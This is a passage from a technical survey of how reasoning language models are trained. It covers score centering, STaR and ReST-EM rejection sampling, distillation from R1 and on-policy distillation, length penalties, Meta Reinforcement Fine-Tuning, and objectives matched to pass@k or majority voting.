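Shen and colleagues report that importance sampling corrects well for outdated weights, because these change the ratios smoothly, but not for the numerical mismatch, which fluctuates. They therefore removed the mismatch by rewriting the low-level calculations so that the sampler and trainer produce bit-for-bit identical results. This slowed sampling by 8.7 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the mismatch removed, REINFORCE Zero, a method that weights tokens by π/μ without clipping, ran stably for 20,000 updates. It could learn from rollouts 64 updates old, and it completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous run.

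A few weeks earlier, Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, had called complete agreement impractical because it slows sampling. Ryabinin blames the instability mainly on drift, a persistent bias between the two programs that builds up with every step. He adds a term to the update to cancel this drift. "Score" is the statistical name for ∇log π. The score averages to zero over a model's own samples, which is why subtracting a baseline is harmless, but it does not average to zero over samples from a slightly different copy.

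In tests on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or beat importance sampling when the sampler used quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits to run faster. Score centering's advantage grew with the size of the mismatch. For outdated rollouts, combining the two corrections worked better than importance sampling alone.

An 8.7 per cent slowdown is modest, so exact agreement now looks more practical than Ryabinin expected. But exact agreement rules out a sampler that rounds more coarsely than the trainer, which is the case where score centering helped most. In December 2026, Lambert listed the training service Tinker and the model Ripple-65B as examples of industry adopting score centering and related methods.

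## Training on selected or borrowed chains of thought

Clipping, importance sampling and score centering all address the policy gradient's need for text from the current policy. A developer who already has a fixed set of good chains of thought can skip these methods and train on the set with the ordinary next-token loss. Good chains of thought are rare on the web, so developers either have the model write them and keep the successful ones, or take them from a stronger model.

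### Keeping the attempts that work

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and thousands of questions that had known answers but no worked reasoning. Each round of their method, whose name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner", has four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and then writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
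2. The trainer keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. On each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new attempt reaches that answer, the trainer keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything it kept. The result writes the attempts for the next round.

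STaR uses hints because the model otherwise gets no training text for the questions it fails, and it stops improving once it solves no new ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when prompted to reason and 60.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them. The score with hints almost matched that of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times as large. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for fine-tuning on answers. Even with hints, the model produced usable reasoning for just 28.7 per cent of the training problems.

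The method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. The method also works poorly when guesses are often right, as with yes-or-no questions, because the filter then keeps a lot of bad reasoning.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints, which in their early tests produced many right answers with wrong reasoning. Their version, ReST-EM, instead had Google's PaLM 2 models make 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and, like Zelikman and colleagues, restarted from the base model in every round. Test accuracy rose by about six percentage points in both subjects.

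Most of the gain came in the first round. On mathematics, the larger model scored 41 per cent after two rounds and 41.9 after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3. On programming, the second round lowered test scores although training scores kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small set of problems. STaR also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, according to *EpiCaR* (2026).

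Singh and colleagues also compared training on model-written and human-written solutions, using the same roughly 5,000 problems and one solution per problem. Training on the model's own solutions worked better. They suggest that these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway, which fits the later findings on forgetting.

### One round as a policy-gradient step

When fine-tuning begins, every kept attempt has the same weight and every discarded one has none. This is the REINFORCE update without a baseline, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues point this out, though STaR only approximates the gradient because it takes the model's most likely tokens instead of sampling at random.

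Training only on successful attempts never directly makes a failed attempt less likely. If 14 of 16 attempts fail with the same mistake, an update with a baseline lowers the probability of all 14. Filtering instead raises the probability of the two successes, and the mistake becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to 1. The two updates agree on average, but with just 16 samples the filtered one is usually noisier.

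The filter also determines how much each problem counts. If the trainer keeps every success, a problem that the model solves in 24 of 32 attempts supplies twelve times as many texts as one it solves twice. The cap of ten texts per problem reduces that to five times, which shifts weight towards hard problems. MaxRL also does this, by a different method.

The equivalence holds exactly only for the first step. After that, the model has changed but the text hasn't, and with enough training the model simply learns to reproduce the kept attempts in their proportions. The earlier example with three thoughts shows where this leads, if each thought keeps its success rate and every round fits the kept text perfectly:

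| Completed rounds | Thought A (10% success) | Thought B (50%) | Thought C (90%) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 35% | 53% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 59% | 71% |
| 3 | 1% | 25% | 74% | 79% |

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that explains why success keeps rising here. Let p be the success rate and q any distribution over correct rollouts. Then

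log p ≥ Σ q(u) · log[π(u | x) / q(u)]

The two sides are equal when q contains the model's correct rollouts in their current proportions, which is the q that sampling and filtering produce. Fine-tuning then raises the right-hand side, so log p cannot fall below its starting value. If every problem gets equal weight, each full round therefore raises the average of log p or leaves it unchanged. MaxRL approximates the same objective. This guarantee holds only with many samples and only on the training problems, so it doesn't rule out the drop that Singh and colleagues saw on programming tests.

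Developers still use single rounds of this kind, usually called rejection sampling, within longer training recipes. One such round produced the 600,000 reasoning examples in the third stage of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also discarded correct attempts whose chains of thought mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Developers can thus use a filter to select for readability without defining a reward for it.

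### Copying a stronger model

DeepSeek also used all 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models, with no reinforcement learning. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, so the set has about 4.3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the size of a pretraining corpus. The table gives single-attempt scores on AIME 2024, the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

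| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
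| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on science and programming, so copying long chains of thought helped most where little outside knowledge was needed. The more important comparison is in the last row, where DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model directly with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 25 points lower on AIME than the distilled model of the same size, even though copying R1 took less compute.

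A few weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a much smaller data set in *s1*. They started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a chain of thought for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. Of the remaining questions, they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and its GPQA score from 49.0 to 56.6.

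When they chose 1,000 questions at random instead, the model scored 36.7 per cent on AIME. The selected 1,000 gave 50.0 per cent under the same conditions. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 per cent, but took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. AIME has only 30 problems, so the model trained on the full set solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected set, which solved four more than the model trained on the random set.

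Only 53.6 per cent of the chosen solutions were correct by the team's own grading. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning more than the solutions. A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, seem unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model already had the ability from pretraining and that fine-tuning activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still interprets the result that way.

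Activation can't be the whole story, though, because the choice of teacher makes a large difference. Muennighoff and colleagues list several distilled models with 32 billion parameters:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's AIME score | Examples | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 79.8 | 17,000 | 63.3 |
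| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 79.8 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

When each was trained on 17,000 examples, the student of R1 scored 20 points higher than the student of QwQ. All four students scored below their teachers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team switched teachers soon afterwards, training its improved s1.1 models on R1's chains of thought instead of Gemini's.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's text

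A student model that learns by copying finished solutions is not trained to continue its own text, which is also the weakness of teacher forcing. R1 would rarely make certain algebra mistakes that a 7-billion-parameter student makes often, so R1's solutions contain few examples of recovering from them. One early mistake can therefore leave the student continuing from text unlike anything in its training data.

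On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher grade it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed it on small T5 models, with students of 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. Let cₜ be the prompt plus everything the student has written before token t, and T the length of the rollout. The version now in common use minimises

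loss = average over student rollouts of (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | cₜ) · log[π(v | cₜ) / π_teacher(v | cₜ)]

where v runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher at one position. It is called the reverse divergence because it averages over the student's choices. The forward divergence averages over the teacher's, as copying the teacher's text does.

Suppose a student has just made a mistake and is choosing its next word, with these invented probabilities:

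| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 |
| "So" | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.86 |
| "Answer" | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.92 |

The reverse divergence here is 0.70. Its gradient is a policy gradient with the last column as the advantage, so training makes "Wait" more likely and the other two less likely. The student learns to check its work at the point where it went wrong, without anyone marking that point.

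The signal is dense because the student gets a separate grade for every token instead of one for the whole rollout. It gets these grades even if every attempt at the problem fails, when GRPO would provide no training signal. Grading also takes little compute, because the teacher generates nothing and can process all the tokens in the rollout in parallel.

Agarwal and colleagues don't differentiate through the student's sampling, so each update corrects a token in the context where it occurred and ignores how that token affected later contexts. This keeps training stable but simplifies the goal of matching the teacher over whole rollouts.

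The reverse divergence penalises a student heavily for writing text to which the teacher assigns very low probability, but hardly at all for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives. That suits a small student, which can't reproduce everything its teacher might write, but it makes the output less varied. In the T5 experiments the best divergence depended on the task, and for arithmetic Agarwal and colleagues reported results with the forward divergence. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved arithmetic performance 1.9 times as much as the older forms of distillation did.

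Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* brought the method wide attention by repeating a result from Alibaba's Qwen3, which had matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that the method reached 70 per cent on AIME 2024 after 1,800 processor-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

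### Several specialists, one student

By 2026 developers were using the method to build their main models as well as small copies. *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD* (Fu, Huang and colleagues) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or something close to it. In the usual recipe, a developer makes several copies of one fine-tuned model and trains each by reinforcement learning to specialize in a single field, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions. A student model then attempts prompts from all the fields, and the specialist in each prompt's field grades every token of the student's rollout.

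The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains why it can help to train specialists separately. If one model trains on all fields at once, updates from different fields may compete, and if it trains on them one after another, the result may depend on the order. Separate training also lets teams work in parallel and test each specialist before it is merged.

The recipes differ mainly in how much of the teacher's output they use:

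| Model | Specialists | Teacher's signal for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2 | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| OneReason | 4 | Probability of the token the student wrote |
| Motif 3 | 7 | Probability of the token the student wrote |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |

Reflection AI distilled the released version of Beam from two specialist teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The long reinforcement learning run described earlier produced one of these teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. They don't all fit on the processors at once, so the software loads each one when it is needed. Only one teacher grades each rollout, so using twelve requires no more grading than using one.

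Using only the sampled token saves memory but makes the signal noisier, because the student learns nothing directly about the other words it could have written. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes its success with this noisier signal to the student having already learned the basics of every field, which kept it close to its teachers. The teacher and student must also use the same tokens. *Intern-Med* (2026) ensures this by starting the specialists and the student from the same model, and it adds a short final stage to restore general abilities.

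*Motif 3* (2026) describes switching off the answer checkers altogether while the student trains. Agarwal and colleagues had shown how to combine a reward with distillation in one objective, but the developers of Solar Open 2 consider this largely redundant because the specialists' probabilities already reflect their rewards. An idealised case makes the point precisely. If a specialist starts as π₀ and reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from π₀, the best possible specialist satisfies

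β · log[π_teacher(u | x) / π₀(u | x)] = R(x, y) − a constant for that prompt

where u is the rollout and y its answer. The left-hand side is a sum over tokens, so the teacher in effect divides one grade for the whole rollout into thousands of small ones. A real specialist only approximates this, and its mistakes go into the small grades too.

Whether the student has to write the text is less certain. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered most of the gain, as long as the specialists had stayed close to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation on fixed text matched on-policy distillation, and that merging the specialists' weights alone achieved most of the improvement. When all the models come from the same parent, the specialists' text is already similar to the student's,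 so there is less mismatch to correct. On-policy training should matter more when teacher and student differ a lot, as R1 and a small Llama do.

### A theorem about imitation

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case against this copying. It compares two ways to improve a base model. A "verifier-free" method imitates n correct solutions from an expert. A "verifier-based" method learns from n of the base model's own attempts, right and wrong, each with a score.

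The score rewards solving the problem in fewer tokens. A model with a budget of H tokens gets 0 for each token until it has found the solution and 1 for each token after that. If H is 1,000, a model that solves the problem at token 300 scores about 700, one that needs 900 tokens scores about 100, and one that fails scores 0.

The theorem needs two conditions on the base model:

- **Heterogeneity.** Its solutions to the same problem differ widely in how many tokens they take.
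- **Anti-concentration.** On every problem, it has at least some fixed chance c of scoring better than its own average by a certain margin. The margin grows with how far the expert may differ from the base model.

Under heterogeneity, n solutions are too few to tell which of many similar experts wrote them. In the worst case, any imitator falls short of the expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. Under anti-concentration, a simple method that learns to predict scores and then maximises them falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/(c·n). If n grows in step with H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays constant. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking n equal to H:

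| H and n | Shortfall of imitation | Shortfall with scores | Imitation's shortfall as a share of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 1 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 1 | 0.3% |

Imitation loses an increasing number of tokens but a decreasing share of the budget, as the last column shows. If the number of solutions stays at 1,000 while the budget grows, the loss stays at about 3 per cent of the budget.

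Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory with GPT2-xl on an artificial task: producing a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in the output. For imitation, they sampled until an attempt succeeded and fine-tuned on the successes, as in STaR. For reinforcement learning, they used a learned predictor of the score. Imitation fell further behind the expert as the budget grew, while reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the budget became so large that the predictor lost accuracy. When they made the base model less heterogeneous, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

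They fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using texts that joined several wrong attempts to a right one. They compared this with best-of-N, where a trained scorer picks among the original model's answers. Best-of-N reached similar accuracy with about an eighth of the inference compute and a sixth of the training data. It also beat s1 at equal inference compute. Imitation again did better on the problems where solutions varied least in length.

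The mathematics experiments don't use reinforcement learning, because it took too much compute at the longer budgets, so they are better evidence for using a scorer at inference than for training with a reward. Their budgets stopped at 8,192 tokens, less than R1's average on competition problems. The names of the two categories are also somewhat misleading. STaR counts as "verifier-free" even though it checks every answer, because the model never learns from its failures or from how quickly it reached each correct answer.

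DeepSeek's comparison doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the model that imitated R1 beat the one trained with rewards by 25 points. The theorem only concerns experts close to the base model, and it measures how far a method falls short of such an expert. R1 was far better than anything the smaller model found through its own reinforcement learning, so the student could fall 7 points short of R1 on AIME and still come out well ahead. The lower bound doesn't cover on-policy distillation, because there the student can get the teacher's feedback on its own mistakes instead of receiving a fixed set of solutions.

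However, DeepSeek first had to train R1 itself, using rewards based on checked answers. Distillation then trained smaller models to imitate R1 with little compute, and one teacher can be used to train any number of students. But the loss in on-policy distillation is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so it doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The 2026 recipes therefore use rewards to make each specialist better than any available teacher, and distillation to combine the specialists.

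## Training for a given inference budget

R1 received the same reward for a correct answer whether it used 500 tokens or 30,000. But people who deploy a model often know in advance how it will use compute. A company may have a fixed price per answer, a programmer may sample eight programs and keep one that passes the tests, and a research team may run a group of agents for hours. Developers can train for these uses by rewarding what the whole system achieves within its budget. The best policy then depends on the budget as well as the problems.

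### Charging for tokens

The simplest change is to subtract a charge for length:

reward = R(x, y) − λ · (thousands of tokens in the rollout)

The best policy under this reward keeps thinking only while another thousand tokens would raise its chance of success by more than λ. Take a model that can think for three different lengths of time about an easy problem or a hard one, with these invented success rates:

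| Tokens | Success on the easy problem | Success on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 8,000 | 96% | 60% |

The length with the highest reward then depends on the charge:

| λ | Tokens on the easy problem | Tokens on the hard problem | Average tokens | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 77.5% |
| 0.04 | 500 | 8,000 | 4,250 | 75% |
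| 0.10 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 55% |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.04 saves tokens on the easy problem and doesn't affect the hard one. At 0.10, the model also stops too early on the hard problem, and average success drops by 20 points.

GRPO can make this worse. If all the rollouts in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. Even a tiny penalty then produces advantages as large as those for correctness, so the model learns to give up early on the problems where it most needs to keep trying. One remedy is to penalize length only in correct rollouts.

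Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measured how a length penalty affected the accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model that had already had one round of reinforcement learning. Further training with GRPO raised its average on five benchmarks from 54.5 to 55.0 per cent. Training with a length penalty instead lowered the average to 50.8 and the score on the 2025 AIME from 36.7 to 30.3. They tested only one penalty on one model, and a milder penalty might have lowered the scores less.

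Most runs also have a hard limit on tokens per rollout, such as the 32,768 used for R1-Zero. A rollout that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward, but below the limit the reward doesn't depend on length. Qu and colleagues point out that nothing then trains the model to be brief on easy problems, and that it may run out of tokens before it answers if users later give it a smaller limit. DeepScaleR's developers started with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and later doubled it. During the first phase, accuracy rose while the rollouts got shorter, so the improvement didn't come from longer thinking.

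No single limit suits every problem. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested the distilled R1 models on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. As the problems got larger, output length grew as a power of problem size, and the chance of success fell roughly exponentially. Larger models could solve larger problems but did not consistently need fewer tokens.

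To let users choose the budget, developers can put it in the prompt during training. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University did this in 2025 with a model called L1. The prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, n_target, and the reward for a rollout of n tokens was

reward = R(x, y) − α · |n_target − n|

With their α of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, or almost a third of the reward for a right answer.

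Low, medium and high effort settings can be trained in the same way, with a different per-word penalty λ for each setting. If the trainer puts "low" in the prompt when λ is 0.10, "medium" when it is 0.04 and "high" when it is 0.01, one set of weights can learn all three rows of the table above. A penalty also lets the model think longer on harder problems, whereas a target doesn't. The commercial settings described earlier behave more like penalties, since they guide the amount of thinking without fixing it.

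### Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning

A per-token penalty applies equally to a useful correction and to a fourth check of an answer that was already right. Qu and colleagues propose Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), which rewards parts of the chain of thought for what they contribute. The name comes from meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to improve over several attempts at a new task. In MRT, all the attempts take place within one chain of thought.

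1. The trainer splits the chain of thought into episodes. An episode is a stretch of reasoning that runs until a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" changes its direction.
2. After episode j, the trainer stops the thinking, tells the model that its time is up and has it answer at once. Several such answers give an estimate of Jⱼ, the chance of success with the thinking done so far.
3. The shortfall after that episode is J*ⱼ − Jⱼ, where J*ⱼ is the success rate of a policy that makes the best possible use of j episodes. The sum of the shortfalls is called the cumulative regret.
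4. Each episode has a progress bonus of Jⱼ − Jⱼ₋₁, which supplements the usual reward for a right answer.

Nobody knows J*, so the trainer can't minimise regret directly. Qu and colleagues measured regret against a perfect solver, with J* equal to 1, but trained with the progress bonus because it depends only on the model's own success rates. The next table applies the bonus to two invented rollouts.

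| Rollout | J at the start | After episode 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Erratic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Both rollouts have the same chance of ending in a right answer, so an outcome reward gives them equal credit on average. The steady rollout would do much better under a short budget. Its last episode added nothing, so the model could have left it out.

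The four progress bonuses add up to 0.7 in both rows because the intermediate values cancel, so adding them to the final reward would not favour the steady rollout. The trainer instead has to compare continuations from points inside the chain of thought. In the reinforcement learning version of MRT, it cuts a rollout after a random number of episodes, samples some continuations that answer at once and others that keep thinking, and compares all their rewards as one group. After the first episode of the steady rollout, immediate answers would succeed half the time and continued thinking 90 per cent of the time, so training favours continuing. After the third episode, both would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so continuing has no advantage.

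A second version builds on STaR. It cuts each rollout where the estimated success rate is highest, keeps the shortened text if the answer produced from that point is correct, and fine-tunes on the kept texts.

The case for MRT rests partly on an analysis of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. When its solutions had 6 to 10 episodes, each additional episode helped. When they had 41 to 45, accuracy often stayed flat and sometimes fell as thinking continued. Stopping early and taking a majority vote among several quick answers did better than continuing. Qu and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards don't teach steady progress. The evidence for this is indirect, since the model was trained only to imitate R1, not with reinforcement learning. Long solutions also tend to come from problems the model was already struggling with.

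The training results are more direct. These are average single-attempt scores on the same five mathematics benchmarks:

| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Length penalty | 50.8 | – |
| MRT | 55.9 | 47.1 |

MRT's gain is two to three times that of GRPO, as Qu and colleagues report, but the difference is only about one percentage point. They attribute the small absolute gains to starting from models that had already been through reinforcement learning or distillation. The token savings were larger. With majority voting, GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, MRT matched the distilled model with a fifth of the tokens. However, MRT requires more sampling during training, and the paper doesn't compare the methods at equal total compute.

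### Beyond the trained length

Qu and colleagues trained these models with a limit of 16,384 tokens and then tested them with up to 32,768, using budget forcing, a technique from *s1* in which software makes the model continue when it tries to end its chain of thought. MRT still had the lowest regret per token. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with STaR on outcomes alone levelled off, and its advantage over the original model disappeared.

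Regret per token averages the shortfall over the entire output, so it can keep falling after accuracy stops rising. The result therefore shows that MRT used the longer budget better than the other methods, but not that its accuracy kept improving up to 32,768 tokens.

Tillman (2026) makes this a general distinction in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Some models improve with more compute only up to the largest amount they used on a task in training, while others keep improving beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. The distinction also applies to the number of loops in a looped model or the number of agents in a team.

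A definition based on the single largest training task would be fragile. If one task out of thousands used 10,000 times as much compute as the rest, the model would learn little from it, yet its budget would count as the training maximum. Tillman therefore uses a threshold N chosen so that tasks with at most N operations each account for 99 per cent of all training compute. He then proposes two measures:

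- **Ceiling.** This is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If gains continue up to 20N and then end, the ceiling is 20.
- **Slope.** Let f be a curve fitted to performance at budgets below N. The slope at a larger budget C is the number s for which actual performance equals f(N) + s · [f(C) − f(N)]. (Tillman calls this number p.)

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent at N, and the fitted curve rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The curve predicts 60 per cent at 10N. The model's slope is 1 if it reaches 60 per cent, 0.5 if it reaches 55, and 0 if it stays at 50.

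Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 could not use budgets beyond their training maximum. He believes that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. Mathematics and cybersecurity are likely candidates because partial progress is easy to recognise in them. If a model can detect that it is getting closer to a solution, continuing is worthwhile however long it has already been working.

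The public measurements are harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested successive generations of agents with growing budgets and concluded that an agent's capability varies with its compute budget. If performance is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead reports that performance levelled off after some number of tokens in every release period it studied.

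These findings don't settle whether newer models extrapolate, because outsiders rarely know how much compute a model used on each task in training. A curve that is still rising may not have reached that amount, N, and one that levels off may be far past it. The best public evidence supports the older limit, because Qu and colleagues knew the training budget of the models that stalled. The claim that newer models have overcome it depends more on Tillman's judgement.

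Extra inference compute is also an inefficient substitute for training. MIRI estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. At any inference budget, the models with more training compute scored higher.

A model can go beyond its trained length if each step of a long attempt resembles a step from training. Qu and colleagues also trained Llama models to write a solution, identify a mistake and return to an earlier step. At test time, they repeated this cycle many times and kept only the last 2,048 tokens in view. The total output could then far exceed the trained length without the model having to read a text of unfamiliar length. Tillman expects that better management of context and teams of agents will improve both ceiling and slope.

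### When one success is enough

A model can also use extra compute to make more attempts at a problem, and this changes which policy is best. Suppose that, of two problems, policy A always solves the first and never solves the second, while policy B solves each 40 per cent of the time. A perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one.

| Attempts per problem | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
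| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Expected reward prefers A, but B is better for anyone who can afford two attempts or more. To train for k attempts, a developer can differentiate pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of the success rate p:

∇pass@k = k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

This is the ordinary policy gradient for the problem, multiplied by a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1). A correct attempt changes the result only if the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and the factor of k appears because any of the k attempts could be the correct one. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at a success rate of 1 per cent, 3.8 at 10 per cent and 0.06 at 50 per cent. MaxRL's objective is a mixture of these terms for different values of k.

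The trainer doesn't know p, but it can estimate the weight from a group of n rollouts. If c of them are correct, it multiplies the contribution of each correct one by

k · C(n−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1)

The fraction is the chance that k − 1 attempts drawn from the other rollouts are all wrong, so the gradient is right on average. With n = 16 and k = 8, each correct rollout has a weight of 4.3 if two rollouts are correct and 0.01 if eight are.

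Even a weight of 8 can't help policy A on the second problem, because it has no successes there to reinforce. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's attempts less varied, as a later section explains, so a pass@k objective is most useful before that happens.

### Matching the objective to the selection rule

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, published in April, extend this idea to other ways of combining attempts. Let P be the chance that the whole system gives the right answer. If P depends on the model only through its success rate p, then

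∇P = (dP/dp) · ∇p

so dP/dp is the weight. For pass@k, it is the factor derived above. For a majority vote among N attempts, they assume that the right answer wins if it gets at least v votes, which gives

weight = N · C(N−1, v−1) · p^(v−1) · (1 − p)^(N−v)

This is approximate, since the number of votes needed depends on how the wrong answers divide. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can estimate it from the rollouts. Here are the weights for 16 attempts if six votes are enough to win:

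| Success rate p | One attempt | pass@16 | Majority vote among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 13.8 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The best problems to train on depend on how the final answer is selected, as well as on the number of attempts. For the same number of attempts, a developer with a perfect checker should concentrate on problems the model rarely solves, while one who relies on a vote should concentrate on problems where the right answer is close to winning, because one success in a hundred attempts never wins a vote.

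Training for best-of-N with graded scores weights each rollout by N · q^(N−1), where q is the fraction of rollouts that score lower. With N = 8, a rollout that scores higher than 95 per cent of the others has a weight of 5.6, while the median rollout has a weight of 0.06.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested these weights on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They also derived a version for supervised fine-tuning. That version divides by P because the fine-tuning objective is a logarithm.

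| Training | Measure | Standard objective | Matched objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, for pass@64 | pass@64 | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| The same two models | pass@1 | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, for pass@16 | pass@32 | 35.8% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, for a vote among 4 | Vote among 16 | 19.2% | 23.0% |

The supervised model gained almost eight points with 64 attempts and lost about two with one. The reinforcement learning gains are less certain because each score has a standard error of about two points. The model trained for a vote among four attempts did better in a vote among 16 than the model trained for a vote among eight, so the number of attempts in training need not exactly match the number in use.

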